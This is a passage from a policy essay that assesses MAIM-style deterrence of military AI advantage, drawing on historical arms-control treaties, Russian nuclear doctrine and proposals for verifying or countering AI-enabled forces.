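Critics raised similar problems with MAIM soon after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Three of the conditions concern the red line. It must be impossible for a state to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. In the four-programme case, the project rule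 fails the first condition, because the builder becomes dominant without crossing any line. The total rule fails the monitoring condition. The combination rule does better on both, but only if the unwanted action is disarming the rival rather than defeating its army.

Abecassis also finds a circular argument in MAIM. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections, but the threat only works if states can already tell when a rival has crossed the line, which is what they need the inspections for. A total rule would make this harder, since inspectors would need access to a whole military, and no army is likely to show a rival its supply plans and targeting software.

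His own proposal is to move the line back to something easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in datacentres. That suits frontier AI, which depends on a lot of visible hardware, but a drone's guidance program runs on a cheap processor, so a limit on advanced chips would hardly affect it.

Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, focuses on errors of observation. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and think it was pursuing superintelligence. It might also miss a new algorithm that matters more than the chips. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 although its developers had used much less infrastructure than their American competitors. A lead that takes ten years to build mostly avoids another of Arnold's worries, that a breakthrough could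 come too fast for rivals to react. But more years of watching also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each annual review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless total above the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 40%.

One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. For example, a limit of 10,000 long-range drones would be fairly easy to check, but better guidance could double what those drones can do. A ban on "decisive superiority" would describe the danger exactly, but nobody could tell when a state had broken it.

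Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise apply vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague, but they think governments could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. If talks failed, an early act of sabotage would show that a state had gone too far.

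This argument works better for rules against obvious events, such as a national blackout, than for limits on a country's total strength. Everyone would recognise a blackout, even if nobody knows how long it would have to last to bring retaliation. An army that installs new supply software has no comparable way of knowing that it has just passed a limit on total strength. Sabotage would not make such a limit much clearer. If the rival disabled the builder's drone factory, the builder would probably conclude that the rival objected to drones rather than to all four programmes together.

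Ambiguity suits the combination rule better. Every nuclear power already knows that its rivals care about being able to retaliate, so a general warning against undermining that ability is easy to understand. Publishing the exact minimum could be a mistake, because the builder would then know how far it could safely go.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would have enough reason to attack. They point out that governments regard training AI models as normal and firing missiles at datacentres as unacceptable. A state would have to be very confident that its rival was about to dominate it before changing that view. The threat of retaliation could also deter a state from sabotage. The US nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination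 to the risk of nuclear war.

Both objections are stronger against a total rule. Buying drones is even more normal than training large models, and one more purchase is less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. Such a change is plausible for a technology most leaders consider new and alarming, but much less so for supply software that their own armies use. *Against racing to AGI* adds that such deterrence needs shared beliefs, since each state must think its rivals regard further progress as extremely dangerous or decisive.

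Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, concentrate on escalation. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM. That answer is much weaker for a total rule, because states already compete in drones and logistics without threatening to bomb each other's factories, and the rule would give them a new reason for war.

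Escalation is an even greater danger when the likely targets are military AI systems. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), an attack on AI infrastructure is more escalatory the more integral the AI is to a state's military. A company's training run may have no military role yet, but the servers behind a targeting system help direct a country's weapons every day, so disabling them could look like the start of a war.

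Sabotage might also achieve little. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them. Delay can still be worthwhile if the rival uses it to catch up. In the four-programme case, stopping one programme would reduce the builder's strength from 2.9 times its original level to 2.2 times, but only until its engineers restored what they had lost.

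### Two treaties that capped military strength

States have previously limited one another's total strength by agreement rather than sabotage. In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain each accepted a ceiling of 525,000 tons for their battleships and battlecruisers. Japan accepted 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Tonnage was a convenient measure because battleships take years to build in dockyards that foreigners can watch. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and each navy relied largely on declarations and its own intelligence.

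Japan had wanted 70% of the American total but accepted 60%. If Lanchester's square law had applied to a battle between the two fleets, the lower ratio would have reduced Japan's fighting strength from 49% of America's to 36%. The ratio remained a grievance in the Japanese navy. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Naval competition shifted to cruisers because the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons but set no limit on their total tonnage. Navies built many cruisers just under that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed most of this gap for the three largest navies, but Japan then understated the weight of some of its new cruisers. A cap on drones would probably push states towards missiles or better software in the same way, and software would be much easier to hide than an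 overweight ship.

The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) gives the text of an agreement that the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990 to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives in Europe. Each alliance could have at most 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The negotiators limited each category separately, so they didn't have to agree on how many tanks an aircraft was worth.

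They also limited how quickly an army could use its weapons. Under later articles, in a copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a state had to keep stored equipment behind a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates, and usually had to give 42 days' notice before taking any out. No single country could hold more than about a third of all the weapons the treaty limited. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the parties could make challenge inspections as well as planned ones, and they watched one another destroy surplus weapons. They destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, as Rosa Hernández notes in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (2023).

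The treaty defined weapons by their physical features. A tracked vehicle counted as a tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a fully rotating gun of at least 75 millimetres. The treaty also had a category for "look-alikes", vehicles built on the same chassis as a troop carrier but altered so that they could not carry a squad, which an inspector could check by looking inside. Looking inside a drone would not reveal which guidance program it was running. The definitions are also out of date. Read literally, "combat helicopter" could include any armed rotary-wing aircraft, even a small quadcopter carrying a grenade.

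The treaty failed for political reasons, not because inspectors could not count tanks. Its ceilings applied to two alliances, one of which dissolved in 1991. Russia ratified a revised version agreed in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from separatist regions of Georgia and Moldova. According to The Moscow Times (2023), Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007, left its consultative group in 2015 and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, more than a year and a half after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. PBS reports that the Kremlin partly blamed NATO's expansion.

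NATO responded by freeing itself from the limits. The US State Department, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said suspension would strengthen defence by removing restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises. Nobody threatened to destroy the Russian tanks that the treaty no longer covered. In both treaties, the penalty for leaving was that the other side could build more.

### Russia's nuclear doctrine

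Russia has published a list of conventional weapons that it considers dangerous as they accumulate. *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the Foreign Ministry's official English version of a policy that President Vladimir Putin approved that November, names several "military risks" that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralise. These include an opponent's deployment of missile defences, precise non-nuclear weapons and unmanned combat vehicles, and a build-up of ordinary forces near Russia's borders.

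Russia separately lists the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, and no build-up is among them. All the conditions are events, such as an attack on facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, or the receipt of reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and are crossing the border. Russia therefore treats build-ups as a reason to worry but reserves its most serious threat for an attack. Its concern for its nuclear response also resembles the combination rule.

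Russia's revised nuclear doctrine lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to conventional attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", while the new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

Ukrainian attacks have since tested these conditions. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with more than 100 small drones hidden in trucks and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. It has also continued to send large numbers of drones across the border. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, which its policy allows but does not require in such cases. The policy also lists uncertainty about when and how Russia would respond as a principle of deterrence. This ambiguity may have discouraged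 other attacks, but it did not prevent these. A vague threat to punish a rival for the sum of its narrow AI advantages would probably be even less convincing.

### Verifying a limit on military AI

Fujimoto and Benz explain why a treaty on military AI would be harder to verify than one on missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep its SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

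One proposal is to limit the computing power that states use for military AI and to monitor it with tamper-resistant equipment. A limit on military systems alone would leave civilian AI free to develop. Its proponents regard the link between military computing and military danger as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The link seems more likely to hold for intelligence fusion and battle planning, which can use a great deal of computing, than for drone guidance. States could evade the limit by training a model in a commercial datacentre and then transferring it to the army.

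Negotiations take years, and the technology may change completely in that time. Fujimoto and Benz therefore also recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. For example, states could announce exercises involving large numbers of autonomous weapons.

### Responses short of sabotage

The rival in the four-programme case could greatly reduce the builder's lead without attacking anything. If it matched the builder's drones and logistics but not its intelligence fusion or cyber defence, the builder's lead after ten years would be 2.9 to 1 instead of 8.2 to 1. By the square law, the builder would then lose 19% of its force in winning a war, up from 6%. Matching requires no red line and no proof of the builder's intentions. Its main drawback is the cost, which can become a reason for war if the competition never ends.

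Countermeasures are often cheaper. After ten years, as few as 26 of the rival's missiles could get through if the builder also had a missile defence. If decoys halved the share of launchers the builder could find, 38 would get through, which is above the rival's minimum. The rival could also reach its minimum by building 16 more missiles of the same kind. Frelinger and Mueller generally favour countering rivals' AI-enabled forces without trying to restrict their progress. This approach works best while the rival can still see what it has to counter.

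Mazarr would add formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence about those programmes and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. The promises would be hard to trust in a crisis, but the other measures would help even if a rival broke its promise. Much of this strategy suits narrow military AI better than superintelligence, because a lead in narrow AI that grows over ten years leaves rivals time to respond.

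A builder's willingness to accept inspections would depend on what they revealed. If inspections let the rival estimate each of the builder's four gains to within three percentage points, its estimate of the total would run from 2.6 to 3.1, and it would know that the builder had passed the limit of 2.5. Such a builder would have strong reason to refuse. A builder without missile defence would have more reason to accept, because it could reassure its rival without revealing how good its software was.

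Negotiated caps would be easiest to agree on for large, visible equipment that the dangerous combination requires. A limit on missile interceptors and their radars would let 52 of the rival's missiles get through after ten years, however good the builder's planning software became. Satellites can count most of the equipment. The ABM Treaty is a precedent, but it is no longer in force, and in 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a nationwide missile defence. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Even a successful cap would protect only the rival's ability to retaliate. The rival would still have to keep up with the builder in drones, logistics and intelligence to avoid losing a conventional war.
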